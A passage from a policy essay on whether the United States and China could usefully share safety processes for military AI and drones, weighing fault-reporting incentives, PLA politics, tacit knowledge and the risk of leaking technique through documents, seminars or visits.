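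Imbrie and Kania cite Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027, as an example of leaders showing more enthusiasm for such weapons than awareness of their risks. They left the question of how much different countries care about reliability to later research, and for Russia it remains largely unanswered in public. The war in Ukraine has since given Russian drone makers extensive combat experience and strong reasons to field new models quickly, so they may have learned more about failures from the front than they could from any foreign manual.

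### Whether an officer would report a fault

Personal consequences influence whether people use a process. Suppose an engineer on a rival's drone programme notices a fault. Reporting it will delay the project and annoy a superior, at a personal cost of R. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless somebody later traces the fault to the engineer, which has probability p and would bring a penalty of C. An engineer who thinks only of these costs reports the fault when

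p × C > R

Suppose R is 2 and C is 10. The engineer will report if the chance of being found out is above 20%. A hazard log that names an owner for each fault might raise that chance from 10% to 30%, which is enough to change the decision. But if a commander punishes anyone who opens a new entry, R might rise to 5, and the engineer would then keep quiet unless the chance is above 50%. The log makes less difference with a learned classifier. If a fault appears only in low sun and leaves no obvious trace, the engineer may put the chance of discovery at 5% with or without a log.

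Confidential reporting of the kind NASA runs for pilots works by reducing R, provided people believe the promise of protection. China's zeroing method may make that promise harder to believe. The method includes both technical and management steps, and one of the management steps is to deal seriously with those responsible. This discourages carelessness, but it also gives people a reason to hide mistakes.

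Political oversight could help or hinder safety processes. The Communist Party controls the PLA through party committees and political officers, who share authority with commanders. A committee that wants good news before an important anniversary can overrule a test engineer. But a party that insists on absolute command of its forces has reason to fear a weapon that fires without orders, and the articles in Bresnick's study repeatedly raise the problem of control. Rules about who may authorise an attack might therefore win political support more easily than rules that protect people who report faults. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick adds that centralised decision-making may limit how well the PLA can use AI to advise commanders.

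Corruption can make the paperwork worthless. Li Shangfu, who had run the PLA's equipment department, lost his post as defence minister in 2023, and the party expelled him over bribery the next year. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence assessments that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and that some silo lids did not work properly. If this was true, officials had presumably signed for the faulty equipment. The purge that followed may have made other officials check more carefully before they sign, or made them less willing to sign a record of any problem.

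Secrecy prevents lessons from spreading within the PLA. Chinese authors describe data that stays within one service, or even one type of equipment. If the navy found that a classifier failed in sea mist, an army unit with the same software might never hear about it. A foreign standard can recommend sharing such findings, but only Chinese commanders can grant access to them.

Xi Jinping called in 2017 for faster development of "intelligentised" forces, and Chinese strategists hope AI will let the PLA overtake the United States. This pressure to field AI need not discourage testing, because an army that expects to fight wants weapons that work, but it does favour testing whether a drone hits its target over testing what else it hits.

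### What written instructions leave out

If the texts are already public, official exchange can add value mainly by bringing people together. Research on tacit knowledge, skill that people use without having written it down, supports this. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of carbon dioxide laser. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none had succeeded from published articles alone, and that every successful laboratory had been in contact with people who had already built one. The builders often didn't know which details mattered. A circuit diagram, for example, did not show that the laser would fail if certain wires were a few inches too long.

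A later case involved scientists on both sides of the Cold War. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion, and for about 20 years Western laboratories could not match their results. A group in Glasgow did so in 1999, after the two teams had visited each other. Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) describes a Russian physicist greasing the thread that held the crystal by rubbing the thread against skin.

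Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). American designers told them that the job depended on judgement acquired over years of work alongside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design and testing stopped for long enough, states could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons even if the documents survived. They also pointed out that Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet took longer to build theirs than Los Alamos had. The Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors, however, which weakens this example.

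If this is right, a state that shares only documents gives away little capability. The rival may also gain little safety, because the skills that prevent accidents are hard to write down too. The rival can easily copy a rule that three officials must sign before a drone is fielded, but not the knowledge of what to ask before signing. Reviewers can sign without exercising that judgement, as QinetiQ did when it approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it.

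The argument applies less to processes that need very little skill, such as having a second person check that a missile unit has realigned its radar after moving. It also applies less to China, which has thousands of experienced engineers who can work out much of what a foreign manual omits. Written guidance will probably help China more than it would help a country with no aerospace industry, but China also needs it less.

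### Documents, seminars and visits

Some forms of exchange can convey more tacit knowledge than others. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections, because nobody appears to have measured the effects of different forms of exchange between rival militaries.

| | Documents | Training and seminars | Peer visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival receives | Rules, forms and definitions | The reasons for the rules, and answers from experienced people | Comments from people who have watched the work |
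| Likely safety gain | Small, unless a rule is new or officials need a text to cite | Moderate, if the participants run real programmes | Large, if managers act on the comments |
| Likely leakage | Very little beyond what is already public | Some technique, because nobody can script every answer | High, in both technique and findings |
| What the sharing state learns | Almost nothing | What the rival asks about and what it avoids | A good deal, if the rival is the host |

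The best evidence that seminars and advice help is the improvement in Chinese airlines after long contact with American regulators and Boeing staff, although that contact was not the only cause. The best evidence for visits comes from the peer reviews at nuclear power stations. The Long March reviews show the risk, since American officials worried most that Chinese engineers could learn from the visitors how to diagnose failures.

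Who visits whom also matters. If Chinese officers toured an American test range, they could see which conditions worried the testers. If American experts went to a Chinese range, they would reveal less about their own drones, but they would pass on some technique with every useful question they asked. Collins found that laser builders who wanted to protect their lead sometimes answered a competitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. An expert on a safety visit could do the same, but would then have to keep quiet about any hazard the hosts had not thought to ask about.

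A seminar could reduce the leakage by using an old accident that both sides can read about, such as a Patriot battery's shootdown of a British Tornado. Chinese and American officers might set up separate mock boards, decide which evidence to request, and then compare their decisions. They could practise the judgement that a manual leaves out, and they would not have to discuss a current weapon. The exercise would still teach the rival something about diagnosing failures, and American participants would need legal advice on how far the discussion could go. It would also not change how Chinese commanders treat engineers who report faults.

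### What the sharing state learns in return

Some former American officials favour talks partly for what Washington could learn. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports on a discussion held in July, before the two governments had announced many details of their AI dialogue. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking to Chinese officials shows where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. Chu also asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

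What the sharing state learns in return could make up for some of what it gives away. Even a discussion limited to process would show which Chinese office can stop a test, or whether anyone can. Repeated Chinese questions about simulators would suggest that the PLA was having trouble with its own. Washington can already learn some of this from Chinese journals, as Bresnick did, but in a conversation it can ask follow-up questions.

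However, Chinese officials can read Chu's remarks too. If they believe Americans attend safety talks to look for weaknesses, they will send people who know little or who recite prepared statements, and neither side will learn much about safety. Pilots who report mistakes to NASA have legal protection, but no comparable rule could stop a rival's armed forces from using an admission that a drone cannot recognise trucks at dusk.
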